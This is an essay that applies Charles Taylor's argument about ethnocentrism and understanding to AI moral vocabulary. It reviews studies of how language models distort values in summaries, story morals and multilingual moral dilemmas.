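# Whether AI can respect many moral traditions without translating them into one or leaving them unexplained

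## The choice between one dominant vocabulary and unexplained preferences

The advice people get when they bring moral questions to an AI system depends on its moral vocabulary, meaning the concepts in which it describes and judges conduct. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he may accept a job abroad, when his widowed mother lives with him and would have to move into a care home. In the vocabulary of individual rights and wellbeing, he has to balance his freedom to lead his own life against her need for care. A sensible answer might be that he may go if the home is a good one, and that he should not let guilt decide for him. The vocabulary of filial piety, the devotion that children owe their parents in Confucian thought, may lead to a different answer. Confucius teaches in the *Analects*, the collection of his sayings, that a son does not travel far while his parents are alive, or has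 a fixed destination if he must. He also remarks that people feed their dogs and horses too, so a son who supports his parents without reverence has done little. On this view, a good care home covers only part of what the man owes his mother, and his guilt may be well founded.

Rights and filial piety each belong to a moral tradition, a body of moral thought and practice that a community hands down, with its own concepts, texts and disputes. Developers who want one system to respect many traditions seem to face a choice between two bad options. The first is ethnocentrism, in which the system describes and judges every tradition in a single dominant vocabulary, most likely the developers' own, as if it were the only possible one. The second is incomprehension, in which the system records what members of each tradition choose and gives the man whatever answer most Confucian respondents would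 pick, without understanding the reasons behind it. This avoids imposing anything on anyone, but the man asked for advice, and the majority's answer alone doesn't give him reasons he could use to decide.

### Taylor's argument about social science

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor considered a similar choice in social science. In *Understanding and Ethnocentricity*, Taylor (1985) asks whether a social scientist has the last word when the people being studied explain their conduct by a view of the world that the scientist does not share. Anyone who condemns a world-view has to stand outside it, and Taylor asks whether an outsider can still understand what the people who hold it are doing. He was writing about anthropology, history and political science, and did not extend the argument to AI himself.

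Taylor starts from a standard for explanations of human action. Rothfork's teaching notes on the essay, *Questions & Answers #4*, explain that an account must do more than predict what people will do. It must also make sense of them as agents, so that a reader can see how beings with those purposes and desires came to act as they did. Somebody with good rainfall records might predict the week of a village's rain dance without knowing what the dancers are doing. Understanding the dance requires the terms in which the dancers say what they admire, what they despise and what they hold worth wanting. Taylor calls these terms desirability characterisations. Tchir points out in *Reconciliation and the Fusion of Horizons* that they concern what people think they ought to want, not just what they happen to want.

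Many of these terms are what philosophers call thick concepts. A thick concept, such as *cruel* or *honourable*, both describes and evaluates, and it gets its meaning from a practice. To apply *unfilial*, a person has to know more than that it is a term of blame. They have to know something about households, mourning and ancestors, and about how a son may properly correct his father. This is why such words often lack an exact counterpart in another language. A person can understand them without sympathy or agreement. Taylor expects a good account to make people's actions clearer than they were to the people themselves, and he allows the scientist to use new words for this after mastering the original ones.

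In *Hermeneutics and the Possibility of Cross-Cultural Understanding*, Hayashi describes naturalists as people who skip the stage of understanding a society in its own terms, because they believe they have a neutral scientific language for describing any society. Taylor replies that this approach fails even as explanation, and he uses Marxist accounts of the Reformation as his example. A historian who holds that the religious quarrels of the sixteenth century were really class conflict has to explain the details to convince anyone, such as why people fought over one doctrine and let another pass. Nobody can explain those details without understanding what the theology meant to those who held it, which is the work the historian had hoped to avoid. Without that understanding, the class story may be true, but nobody can show that it explains anything. Taylor also sees a political danger. When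 the scientists come from a dominant culture, other people's descriptions of themselves end up counting as mistaken to the extent that they differ from the scientists' own.

The opposite view is that outsiders cannot correct a people's own account of what they do. Taylor calls this the incorrigibility thesis and associates it with the British philosopher Peter Winch, who argued in the 1960s that anthropologists misjudged the magic of the Azande, a people of central Africa, by holding it to the standards of science. Taylor agrees that such judgements go wrong, but he objects that an account given only in a society's own terms cannot allow that its members may be confused or deluded about something, as the members of every society sometimes are.

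*Overcoming Incommensurability Through Intercultural Dialogue* (Healy, 2013) raises a further problem with the incorrigibility thesis. If no outside comparison is legitimate, outsiders have no more ground for admiring a culture than for condemning it, so the respect that the thesis was meant to secure has no basis. Healy is more generous to Winch than Taylor is, though. Winch urged people to learn from other cultures, and he named birth, death and sexual relations as notions that shape life in every known society. He was not a strong relativist, and the incorrigibility thesis may describe the views of some of his readers better than his own.

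Taylor traces both errors to the same assumption, that the language for understanding another society has to be either theirs or ours. His main example is magic. James Frazer, an early anthropologist, saw magic as a mistaken technology. On his view, people dance in a drought to make it rain, and the method does not work. *Claves epistemológicas en el enfoque de Charles Taylor para entender otras culturas* (Olaciregui-Berrouet and Gracia-Calandín, 2022) treats this view as flagrant ethnocentrism presented as scientific neutrality. On the opposite reading, the dance is purely expressive. The tribe dances to recover its sense of the meanings it lives by, which the drought threatens, and it does not matter whether rain follows. This reading seems more respectful because it does not accuse the dancers of a mistake, but they may well believe that they are bringing rain.

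Taylor suggests that the two readings share a mistake. Both rely on a modern Western division between controlling the world and expressing one's place in it. The dance belongs to a kind of activity in which people have not yet separated the two. The words "not yet" could suggest that the modern West is more advanced. According to Tchir, Taylor rejects that picture in later work and allows for several lines of development, many of them incompatible.

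### Perspicuous contrast and the fusion of horizons

Reading magic as an activity that does not separate control from expression is a small example of Taylor's third option, a "language of perspicuous contrast". In such a language, one can describe both ways of life as alternative responses to what Taylor calls "human constants", which include birth, death, marriage, drought and plenty. For magic, the contrast is between societies that join the practical and the symbolic and societies that keep them apart. Neither side would have described itself this way beforehand. Frazer's readers, for example, did not think of their own technology as the result of splitting an older activity in two. Using the new language does not commit anyone to approving of everything it describes. It may show that the other society's understanding of itself was distorted, or that ours was, or both.

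Much depends on whether one can name the constant without taking sides. Hayashi thinks this is fairly easy for natural and biological events. An observer can see that a dance takes place in a drought before knowing what the dance means. Marriage is harder, because one has to interpret a good deal of a society before one can say which of its arrangements count as marriages. Religion may be harder still. Taylor's *Gadamer on the Human Sciences* (2002), a chapter in a handbook on the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, returns to the problem through the Spanish conquerors of Mexico, who explained Aztec human sacrifice by saying that the Aztecs worshipped the Devil. Although this description was about as ethnocentric as possible, Taylor credits the Spaniards with seeing correctly that the counterpart of the sacrifices in their own society was the Church and the mass. He compares them favourably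 with a modern social scientist who explained the sacrifices by a need for protein, which would make the counterpart the slaughterhouse. But Taylor cannot find a neutral name for the thing of which the mass and the sacrifice are rival versions. "Religion" carries too much of its Western meaning, and even "numinous" has its dangers. He concludes that the thing exists but has no culture-free name.

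Taylor describes his language of contrast as very close to Gadamer's fusion of horizons. For Gadamer, a horizon is the range of what people can make sense of from their place in history, and it moves as they move. To understand another person or a text is to widen one's own outlook through the encounter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans-Georg Gadamer*, this process changes both the familiar and the alien, it never ends, and no method can produce it. Gadamer also thought of understanding more as an event than as something an interpreter does. Figal, in *The Doing of the Thing Itself* (2002), compares the interpreter to someone who joins in a song that others have already begun.

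Taylor illustrates the change with the word "opinion". Modern readers easily speak of the religious opinions of people in other ages, as if everybody had always chosen their beliefs for themselves. A reader who sees that this is wrong can understand those people's beliefs without distortion, and also learns that holding personal opinions on such matters is a peculiarity of the reader's own society. The reader's vocabulary then has room for several ways of holding something to be true, which is more than either side had at the start.

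A language of perspicuous contrast is something a person can write down and others can read, test and improve, whereas a fusion of horizons is a change in a person. An anthropologist could publish an excellent contrast and remain as sure as ever that there is only one way to live, in which case no fusion has taken place. Taylor does not separate the two ideas this clearly. Hayashi complains that Taylor never explains how they are related, and in the chapter on Gadamer, Taylor describes fusion as both a bridging language and a change in the person who learns to speak it. The distinction is still useful for AI, because a system has to produce a certain kind of text to make a contrast but would have to undergo some change itself to reach a fusion. What that change could mean for a machine is a question for later.

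Hayashi has a more basic doubt, which is that distant cultures may lack the ties found in Gadamer's examples. Those examples are mostly old texts from the reader's own tradition, and centuries of influence have already connected the reader to them. If people from distant cultures talk and fail to agree, the only advice Hayashi can find in this school of thought is to keep talking. He suggests that long dealings between two peoples, through trade, migration and even war, might build a tradition that could connect them instead.

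### Carrying the choice over to AI

AI can easily repeat the ethnocentrism of Taylor's naturalists. A chatbot does so when it turns every moral question into one about rights, harms and consent, and it may present those terms as neutral just as confidently as they did.

Winch wanted to describe a society from within, including its reasons. An AI system that works from recorded choices has only preferences, which here means rankings of options that leave out why people rank them that way. Such a record falls short of Taylor's opening requirement, since it may predict people's answers very well without making them any more understandable. It also resembles the incorrigibility thesis in that an outsider has no way of finding a mistake, because the record contains no reasons to examine. Leaving preferences unexplained is therefore a poorer position than the one Taylor attacked under Winch's name,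 though it can look just as modest.

Even the word "values", which AI researchers use when they speak of aligning systems with a group's values, is not quite neutral. Taylor observes in the chapter on Gadamer that the word "value" implies something chosen, and that this understanding may be completely absent in other societies. A devout person might say that God's law binds everyone whether they value it or not. The word is hard to avoid, but a researcher who collects the "values" of such people has already begun to translate their beliefs into another vocabulary.

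An anthropologist usually describes one group of people to another, whereas a chatbot talks to the people it describes. The man with the widowed mother may learn part of what he knows about filial piety from a chatbot. Taylor's essay builds on his earlier argument that people use theories to define themselves and that these definitions shape what they do. If chatbots' accounts have the same effect, a distorted account of a tradition could in time change the tradition. Developers would then have a stronger reason to care about the choice than most social scientists have had.

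### How a language model gets its values

A language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time by estimating what is likely to come next. Its moral outlook, so far as it has one, comes mainly from three sources.

The first source is the training text, an enormous collection of web pages, books and other writing. By learning to predict this text, the model picks up how people argue, what they praise and what they find shocking. A model could learn most about a tradition's reasons from this source, because commentaries, sermons and legal rulings are full of them. The mix of texts can also introduce ethnocentrism. If most of what the model reads about *dharma*, a Hindu and Buddhist concept that covers duty, law and the right order of things, was written by outsiders for outsiders, it will learn their way of describing the concept as the normal one.

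Next comes preference training, in which developers adjust the model toward the answers that human or AI raters choose. A rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. In a common version of the method, the developers then fit a second model that gives every answer a score r, such that

P(a rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If 70 per cent of raters pick A, the fitted difference in scores is the natural logarithm of 70/30, or about 0.85. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. One rater may have picked A because it honoured the mother and another because it was shorter, but both choices count the same. The 30 per cent who picked B may all belong to one tradition and share a single good reason, but their choices only make the difference in scores somewhat smaller. The method therefore produces incomprehension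 almost by design. It can also introduce ethnocentrism through the choice of raters and the instructions that tell them what a good answer looks like.

Developers also use written principles. They may train a model on a document that describes how it should behave, or have an AI rater judge answers against a list of rules. Principles have an advantage over unexplained choices because their authors can include reasons, and outsiders can read the document and object to it. But someone has to choose the vocabulary they are written in. A rule to respect each person's autonomy sounds like common ground to people who already think of a grown son as an individual who makes his own choices, but in a tradition that understands him first as a son, the rule settles part of the question in advance.

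The two failures can occur together. A company might survey people in fifty countries with a questionnaire drawn entirely from one country's moral debates, then fit its model to the percentages. It would have a record of people's answers without their reasons, expressed in that one country's moral terms.

### Three tests

Applying the same three tests to each case makes it easier to compare cases as different as an experiment on summaries and a company's meetings with clergy. The tests, set out below, are original to this report. They draw on Taylor, but neither he nor Gadamer proposed them. They assess the accounts of moral traditions that a system gives or relies on, and leave open whether the system understands those traditions.

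An account of a tradition passes the **recognition** test if informed adherents would accept it as fair, even where they dispute it. Taylor comes close to this standard in a later essay where, as Tchir reports, a good contrast states the differences between two cultures to the satisfaction of both sides. *Comparativists and cosmopolitans on cross cultural conversations* objects that Taylor, despite his talk of conversation, treats the people being interpreted as passive recipients rather than active participants. This objection is one reason to make the test explicit, since it gives those people a role in judging the account.

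The test does not bring back the incorrigibility thesis, because adherents may find an account fair and still reject its conclusions. Informed adherents know the tradition's texts and disputes from inside, and they should come from more than one side of those disputes, since no tradition is uniform. They may still disagree about whether the account is fair. Taylor's *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* (1971) raises the same difficulty for interpretation in general. An interpreter who meets someone unable to see that a reading makes sense has to appeal to an understanding that this person may not share. The test therefore gives evidence of fairness, but that evidence will sometimes be mixed.

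An account of a tradition should also let readers work out what the tradition implies for a case that is not in the data. Suppose a man proposes to hire a live-in nurse for his mother and to call her by video every evening. A table showing that 70 per cent of respondents think grown children should live with their parents does not help readers assess this plan. An account that includes Confucius's distinction between feeding parents and revering them helps somewhat. The nurse takes care of the feeding, so the remaining question is whether a nightly call can be an act of reverence or is only a way of getting the duty over with. Confucians may disagree about the answer, but readers can see what the disagreement would be about.

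A correct prediction should not be enough to pass this test, because a model trained on enough past answers will often predict the next one without giving any reasons. To pass, the account has to include the steps that lead to the answer, so that an adherent who thinks the answer is wrong can identify the faulty step. Many collections of survey data would fail this test, though they would do well on recognition, since respondents would agree that this is how they answered.

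The reverse test is whether the account also describes the dominant tradition as one option among others. For Taylor, ethnocentricity is taking one's own ways of acting and thinking for the only conceivable ones, and understanding another society ought to shake people out of it. A chatbot fails this test if it introduces filial piety as a belief held in certain cultures but treats a grown son's right to his own life as a plain fact, even if it speaks respectfully of Confucius. To pass, it would have to present both as answers to what grown children owe their ageing parents. It would also explain that one of these answers treats adults as separate choosers who leave most of their dealings with each other to affection and agreement, and that this view is rather unusual in human history.

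Even a skilful and sympathetic translation into the dominant vocabulary can fail the reverse test. There may be a commercial reason to expect such failures. Taylor writes that real understanding always has an identity cost, which the ruled have often had to bear in the past. If an answer passed the test, users from the dominant tradition would bear it, because they would see their common sense presented as one custom among several. If the raters in preference training come mostly from the same tradition, they may well give such answers lower ratings.

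## A model that changed the values of the texts it summarised

Summarising is a modest test of whether a language model can pass on a moral view that is uncommon in its training text. Nobody asks the model for an opinion, and readers can compare the summary with the original. Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026), in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, report such a test on GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020. They ran it in the summer and autumn of 2021, before ChatGPT and before developers routinely trained models to follow instructions or avoid offence. Over 93 per cent of GPT-3's training text was in English, and the researchers expected its summaries to reflect mainstream US values.

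The seven researchers had ties to ten countries and spoke six languages. Each picked texts from a culture they knew, looking for a clear value that might conflict with majority opinion in the United States. They judged American opinion mainly by the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey. They gave GPT-3 a short extract with one of two ready-made prompts from OpenAI. One added "TL;DR", internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read", and the other asked for a version that a second grader, a child of about seven, could follow. They usually ran English texts six times and other texts ten to twelve times. They then set aside the incoherent outputs and discussed whether the value had changed in the rest.

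Nobody can repeat the experiment, because OpenAI kept changing GPT-3 while the team was working and the original model no longer exists.

### Sources and summaries side by side

Australia tightened its firearms law in 1996, after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur. In the extract, owning a gun is "a privilege that is conditional on the overriding need to ensure public safety". One of GPT-3's summaries began accurately enough, with the ban on automatic weapons and the need to prove a "genuine reason" for owning a gun. It then warned of "the end of the right to self-defense" and urged Australians to have their representatives vote against the bill, although it had been law for 25 years. This change from a privilege to a right is the study's clearest case of one moral vocabulary replacing another, but it was the only reversal in six runs. Four of the other five outputs kept the value reasonably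 well, and the fifth blamed the Greens. In the survey data, 69.5 per cent of Americans put freedom before security, compared with 51.2 per cent of Australians.

GPT-3 did worse with Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex* (1949), a founding work of modern feminism. The extract describes, with irony, the average Western man's ideal woman, who submits freely but resists just enough to make it a conquest. In one output, "nice guys" are boring and "women are attracted to men who are dangerous", which turns de Beauvoir's criticism of men's desires into dating advice. In French, GPT-3 copied out the passage and added that it was a call to rape. The team judged three of the nine outputs faithful.

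Johnson and colleagues connect the remark about rape with a poll in which 25 per cent of Americans, but only 8 per cent of the French, agreed that women often invent or exaggerate claims of abuse. The connection is hard to follow, because people who doubt such claims would be unlikely to read de Beauvoir as calling for rape. A model might produce the same sentence just because it missed the irony.

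The third main example is a statement Angela Merkel made as German chancellor during the 2015 refugee crisis. She describes the exhaustion and fear of people fleeing and says that Germany must deal with them according to clear principles drawn from its constitution. One output began "I am in favor of limiting immigration" and cited humanitarian and economic reasons. Another agreed that refugees deserved help but added that Germany could not take everyone and had to decide who came. Results varied so much that the team ran this text twenty times. They counted six faithful outputs, ten that drifted and five that were more or less nonsense, although these counts add up to 21 rather than 20.

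The team sees American arguments about scarcity and border security in these outputs. But GPT-3 wrote them in German, and many Germans were calling for limits in 2015. The team also identified the extract's value as a duty of prosperous countries to take in refugees, but the extract leaves open what the principles require.

The most consistent change involved *laïcité*, the French principle that separates religion from the state. An official commission wrote in 2003 that most citizens saw it as a basis of national unity and a guarantee of individual freedom. Only one of twelve outputs kept that view. One of the others contained the claim that an undemocratic French government bans religious symbols out of fear of Islamism. Another contained the claim that many people agree that Muslims are a threat to France. An American critic of *laïcité* might have written the first. The second was in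 French and reflects a dispute within France that did not depend on American influence.

Only the first version of the study, *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (Johnson, Panai and colleagues, 2022), includes a better example of an American question displacing a local one. The Philippine constitution declares marriage inviolable, and divorce is illegal there for most people. GPT-3's outputs focused on the need for marriage to be heterosexual. This comes close to ethnocentrism in Taylor's sense, since the outputs addressed who may marry when the text was about whether a marriage may end.

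### Why the United Nations texts held up better

An extract from the United Nations convention on discrimination against women gives women and men the same right to decide how many children to have and when. Johnson and colleagues judged that seven of eight outputs kept this value. They judged that the model also preserved the values in a passage on the environment from UNESCO's recommendation on AI.

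They suggest two reasons why these documents kept their values. Many countries wrote them together, so no single culture's outlook dominates, and the drafters chose settled, deliberately neutral wording, which leaves a model few openings for reinterpretation. A simpler explanation is that GPT-3 had already been trained on a lot of English text about equal rights, so it had nothing to translate. The 2022 version reports that a speech by Tarana Burke, the American founder of the #MeToo movement, also kept its value, even though countries hadn't negotiated its wording. If the simpler explanation is right, the result is weak evidence that human rights language is common ground between traditions.

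The finding is shaky. In 2022 the team listed the same women's convention among the texts whose values had changed, with outputs leaning towards "pro-life" views. The 2026 article presents it as a text whose values stayed stable. But the extract does not mention abortion, and one of the eight outputs calls it a human right. In another, the UN's opinions about how to treat women are all bad. One output for the UNESCO passage, which obliges everyone involved in AI to reduce its environmental damage, was that the future of AI is bright but not without challenges. The team would probably have counted that as a change in values if it had been as strict as it was with Merkel.

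### American values or ordinary error

The findings depend heavily on the coders, because the same people chose the texts, named the value in each and decided whether a summary had kept it. On the women's convention, their verdict changed between versions. They defend studying rare outputs, which they call "beachcombing", by arguing that one bad summary in six runs becomes many when millions of people use a model. This is a good reason to report the firearms summary, but it doesn't explain why the summary went wrong.

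A rival explanation is that GPT-3 was continuing the text rather than summarising it. Its developers had trained it only to continue text, and on the web a long legal extract and "TL;DR" are often followed by an angry comment. The firearms output reads like a gun lobby's circular, and GPT-3 may have been imitating one. The training text would still explain why it imitated a circular from that side and not the other. In other cases the model could barely handle the language. Its output on a Lithuanian president's speech about Soviet deportations included a nearly meaningless phrase that translates as "punishments of respect".

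Models also distort texts in summaries when no cultural difference is involved. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) measured how often models changed the framing of product reviews and media interviews, for instance from neutral to positive. Most models did so in 14.5 to 16 per cent of cases, and one did so in 34.5 per cent. The comparison with the GPT-3 study is rough because the models and measures differ, but ordinary error might produce about one reversal in six firearms summaries, while eleven failures in twelve on *laïcité* are much harder to explain that way.

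The team tested very few American texts of similar difficulty, which would have made a useful control. One was Malcolm X's 1964 speech "The Ballot or the Bullet", which warned Black Americans that both parties had exploited them. GPT-3 turned it into repeated claims that the Democrats were the party of slavery and the Ku Klux Klan. Because the speech and speaker were American, distance from the United States cannot be the whole explanation for the model's failures. The dominant vocabulary in its training text may have come from online partisans more than from a national culture.

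Newer models follow instructions far better, yet they still change the meaning of what people write. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave 86 student essays about self-driving cars to small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections, the meaning shifted, and in much the same direction with every model. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. After the grammar edit, the conclusion was that America was not ready until it could introduce them efficiently "to truly reap their advantages". The experiment supports the general worry that models alter meaning, but it did not compare cultures, so it does not show whether they shift texts towards American values.

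Better prompts can help models preserve a text's values. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (2025) had models identify the morally loaded words in a news article and keep them in the summary, and readers found that this preserved the moral framing better. If the model had been told to keep the word "privilege" when summarising the Australian law, its summary could not so easily have become a defence of gun rights.

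### The same stories in fourteen languages

Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, compared models with people on a more open task, drawing a moral from a story. They took Wikipedia plot summaries of fourteen novels, one from each of fourteen countries, including Brazil, Egypt, Hungary, Japan, Korea and the United States. They used machine translation to get every summary in all fourteen languages, from Arabic to Swedish. Three people wrote a moral for each story in each language, for a total of 588. Seven models did the same task, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer systems have since replaced. Wu and Piper prompted each model to imagine being a native speaker who had grown up in the relevant country.

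To compare two morals, Wu and Piper used programs that turn a sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. For two lists u and v, the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they have nothing to do with each other.

Two people who had read the same story in the same language wrote morals with an average similarity of 0.429. The average was 0.472 between a person and GPT-4o, and 0.473 between a person and Gemini. So the two large models were slightly closer to people than people were to each other, perhaps because they produce something near the average human answer. The five smaller models scored below 0.429.

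Across languages, however, the models' morals for the same story were more alike than people's. Human morals had a similarity of about 0.42, Gemini's 0.571 and GPT-4o's 0.677, which is 62 per cent above the human level. Twelve of GPT-4o's fourteen morals for a Dutch detective novel contained the word "justice". Answering as a Korean, it wrote that justice ultimately prevails, and as a Swede, that justice might require "taking the law into one's own hands". A Korean reader of the same story wrote that "sometimes not knowing is a remedy", and a Czech reader that "even an old hand can make a mistake".

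The human answers complicate the interpretation of this as cultural flattening. People who shared a language agreed only about 0.01 more than people who did not, so most of the variety that the models lack is between individuals. Hundreds of people wrote the human morals, while a single model wrote all of GPT-4o's. To isolate the cultural part, one would have to ask GPT-4o for several Korean morals to the same story and check whether they resemble each other more than they resemble its French ones. Wu and Piper could not check this because they collected only one answer per story and language.

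They also sorted the morals by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, benevolence and power. When GPT-4o did the sorting, 35.9 per cent of human morals fitted none of the ten, compared with 2.6 per cent of the models' morals. When Gemini did it, the figures were 4.8 and 0.1 per cent, so the gap was in the same direction but much smaller. Many human morals are remarks about how life goes, such as "Fate always finds you", and promote no particular value. The models' morals tended to promote widely shared values like security and benevolence and mostly left out rarer ones like power and hedonism.

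Part of this may come from the prompt, which asked the models for morals that reflect values "important and widely accepted in your culture", while the human participants only had to give the story's central lesson. The sample is also small, with one novel per country, and everyone worked from a plot summary. The study is good evidence that these models offer a narrower range of morals than people do, but weaker evidence that the models translate other traditions into a Western vocabulary. Wu and Piper did not test whether the shared morals were closer to American answers than to Egyptian or Korean ones.

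### Would adherents recognise the results?

GPT-3's worst summaries clearly fail the recognition test. The researchers who rejected them knew the cultures involved, but the team did not recruit judges from several sides of each dispute. This hardly matters for some texts, because an Australian farmer who resents the firearms law would still deny that it rests on a right to self-defence, and a Muslim critic of *laïcité* could see that the commission had not called Muslims a threat to France.

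The story morals seem to do much better. In a further survey, Wu and Piper collected over 2,100 judgements from readers in the fourteen languages, who chose between two morals at a time. Readers preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones in every comparison, even when someone from their own country had written the human moral for the same story. When both morals were written by humans, readers slightly favoured the one from their own culture.

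Readers can prefer one of two sentences without accepting either as a fair account of their tradition, and the survey recruited readers by language and residence, not by their knowledge of any tradition. The recognition test can detect a summary that reverses the meaning of a law, but it can also pass an answer too general to belong to any particular tradition. Hardly anyone in the fourteen countries would object to the moral that justice ultimately prevails, because it leaves out whatever they might disagree about. Preference training on readers' approval of such answers could push later models further towards them.

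## Moral dilemmas put to models in different languages

To answer a moral dilemma, a model has to reach a verdict and give reasons for it, whereas the moral of a story can be a single sentence vague enough to suit readers in fourteen countries. When a model answers a dilemma in Hindi or Arabic, it might reason in the moral terms of people who speak that language, or it might translate the reasoning it would have used in English. Translating would be a form of ethnocentrism that is hard to notice, because the answer would sound local to the person who asked.

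*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) put moral dilemmas to language models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. A later revision covers 13 models that anyone can download, including some released in 2026. The dilemmas come from four collections. The two English ones are MoralExceptQA, which has 148 cases about when people may break a rule, and the much larger ETHICS, which has separate parts on common sense, duty, justice, wellbeing and character. The third, CMoralEval, is Chinese. The team machine-translated these three into the other languages. The fourth, UniMoral, needed no translation because speakers of each language had judged dilemmas written in that language.

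Each model read a dilemma, reasoned step by step in the same language and gave a verdict. The team then compared the verdicts with people's, using a score that is 1 when all of them match. On UniMoral the models averaged 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. They agreed most with English speakers, even though the verdicts in each language were compared with the judgements of that language's own speakers. On the Chinese dilemmas, answering in Chinese gave no advantage, and Russian scored slightly higher, at 0.51.

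So the verdicts changed with the language, but not to match those of its speakers. The team also checked whether the moral values of the people who had judged the UniMoral dilemmas predicted the models' choices. The team measured these values with a questionnaire from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into types such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Care did not predict the choices in any of the six languages, and no value predicted them in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. But the test used only 194 dilemmas per language, so it could easily have missed a modest link.

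Some of the differences look like errors. In one item, a person stops exercising with a trainer who has overworked herself and is taking a break. The model accepted this excuse in Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish, but in Arabic it called the decision unreasonable because the trainer could no longer train effectively. That answer doesn't seem to reflect any Arab moral tradition. A Hindi score of 0.32 is worse than guessing, which would score about 0.5 on evenly balanced two-way questions. The best performer overall was Qwen3.5-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In Hindi it scored 0.93 on the justice items but 0.13 on the duty items, where it scored at least 0.77 in every other language. Missing or misread answers would explain such a gap better than a Hindi moral outlook would.

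### How the study classified moral reasoning

To find out what lay behind the verdicts, Farid and colleagues had another model, Meta's Llama 3.3, score how much each of ten ethical theories influenced each explanation Qwen3.5-27B had written. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effect on overall wellbeing, led in five languages, with shares between 0.38 and 0.56. The exception was Hindi, where deontology, which holds that people should follow moral rules and duties whatever the consequences, led with a share of 0.38. Appeals to God's commands had a share of at most 0.03 in every language, including Arabic.

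The team concludes that outcome-based reasoning associated with the West extends to languages where one would not expect it, while the Hindi result fits earlier research on the importance of duty in South Asia. The prompts weaken the first conclusion because many specified which kind of ethics to apply, and one Hindi prompt even described the model as an expert in utilitarian ethics. Most of these prompts belong to ETHICS, which seems to have supplied about three-quarters of the items. If a model gets matching instructions in six languages, some of the similarity in its reasoning will come from the instructions.

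The study also lacks a human comparison, since Llama did not score explanations written by Arabic or Russian speakers. These speakers may weigh consequences just as often when they discuss everyday cases. Such reasoning is not exclusively Western either. The Mohists, rivals of the early Confucians, judged practices by whether they benefited everyone.

The instructions cannot explain why the Hindi results differed, but the erratic Hindi scores make that difference hard to trust. Even if the difference is real, a model could speak of duty in Hindi and still misjudge what Hindi speakers think duty requires, and the models agreed with people least in Hindi.

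The team could search the training text of one mainly English-trained model, OLMo 2, for phrases that reappeared in its answers. Only about 3 per cent of the English answers matched word for word, and the share was similarly low in other languages. The matching pages were mostly in the language of the answer, so the model was not simply translating a fixed set of English pages. But these pages were not the best sources for a moral tradition. The ten that matched its Chinese answers most often included articles from essay-writing services and commentary on the video-game industry, but no recognisable classical text. The team warns that a shared phrase does not prove that a page influenced a verdict.

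### The language of the question and the language of the reasoning

Farid and colleagues changed the input language and the reasoning language together, so a model that read a dilemma in Hindi also reasoned in Hindi. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, varied them separately for English and Chinese. They used 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and 1,048 that they adapted from CMoralEval. Nine models judged the dilemmas in all four combinations of input and reasoning language.

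The percentages of Reddit narrators that Magistral, a model from the French company Mistral, condemned show how the method works:

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Story in English | 46.3 | 29.9 |
| Story in Chinese | 46.5 | 38.5 |

Let Y(s, t) be the percentage condemned when the story is in language s and the reasoning in language t. The effect of the reasoning language is the average change across each row:

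½ (|Y(en, zh) − Y(en, en)| + |Y(zh, zh) − Y(zh, en)|) = ½ (16.4 + 8.0) = 12.2 points.

Averaging the changes down the columns in the same way gives the effect of the story's language, which is 4.4 points.

Across the nine models, Li and colleagues report average effects of 7.16 points for the reasoning language and 3.46 for the story's language on the Reddit dilemmas, and 6.88 and 3.34 on the Chinese dilemmas. The two-to-one ratio is less certain because the percentages in the paper's appendix give different averages, about 11 and 7 points for the Reddit dilemmas and 6 and 2 for the Chinese ones. The reasoning language has the larger effect in both sets under either calculation.

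These figures measure how harsh a model is overall, so they can miss changes that cancel out. If a model condemns ten people it had acquitted and acquits ten it had condemned, its percentage stays the same. Changing either the story's language or the reasoning language reversed about 18 per cent of individual verdicts on the Reddit stories. On the Chinese dilemmas, changing the story's language reversed about 16 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for the reasoning language. So although the reasoning language has more effect on how strict a model is overall, the story's language has at least as much effect on which people it condemns.

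Most models became more lenient when they reasoned in Chinese. To see whether their priorities had also changed, Li and colleagues estimated how strongly concerns such as care, loyalty and authority in a story predicted each model's verdict. The ranking of these concerns hardly changed between languages, with an average correlation of 0.88, but the models' baseline readiness to condemn anyone at all did.

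Individual cases can suggest a larger difference between languages. In one, a woman takes in her sister's family after they lose their home, then asks her sister and brother-in-law to stop showering together. In English, one model judged her wrong for imposing a needless restriction on guests under extreme stress. In Chinese, it judged in her favour on the grounds that homeowners may set basic rules and shared bathing "can cause awkwardness in Chinese family culture". In another case, a platform administrator deleted every controversial thread about a public figure. This was judged to be censorship in English, but excused in Chinese on the grounds that social media management in China emphasises "a clean cyberspace".

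The researchers chose these cases because the verdicts reversed and the values shifted a lot, so the cases are not typical. They also show that a language is only loosely tied to a moral tradition. The original post about the shower doesn't suggest that the family is Chinese. A clean cyberspace is a goal of Chinese government policy, and a Confucian, a Buddhist and a liberal in Shanghai could each reject it as a reason.

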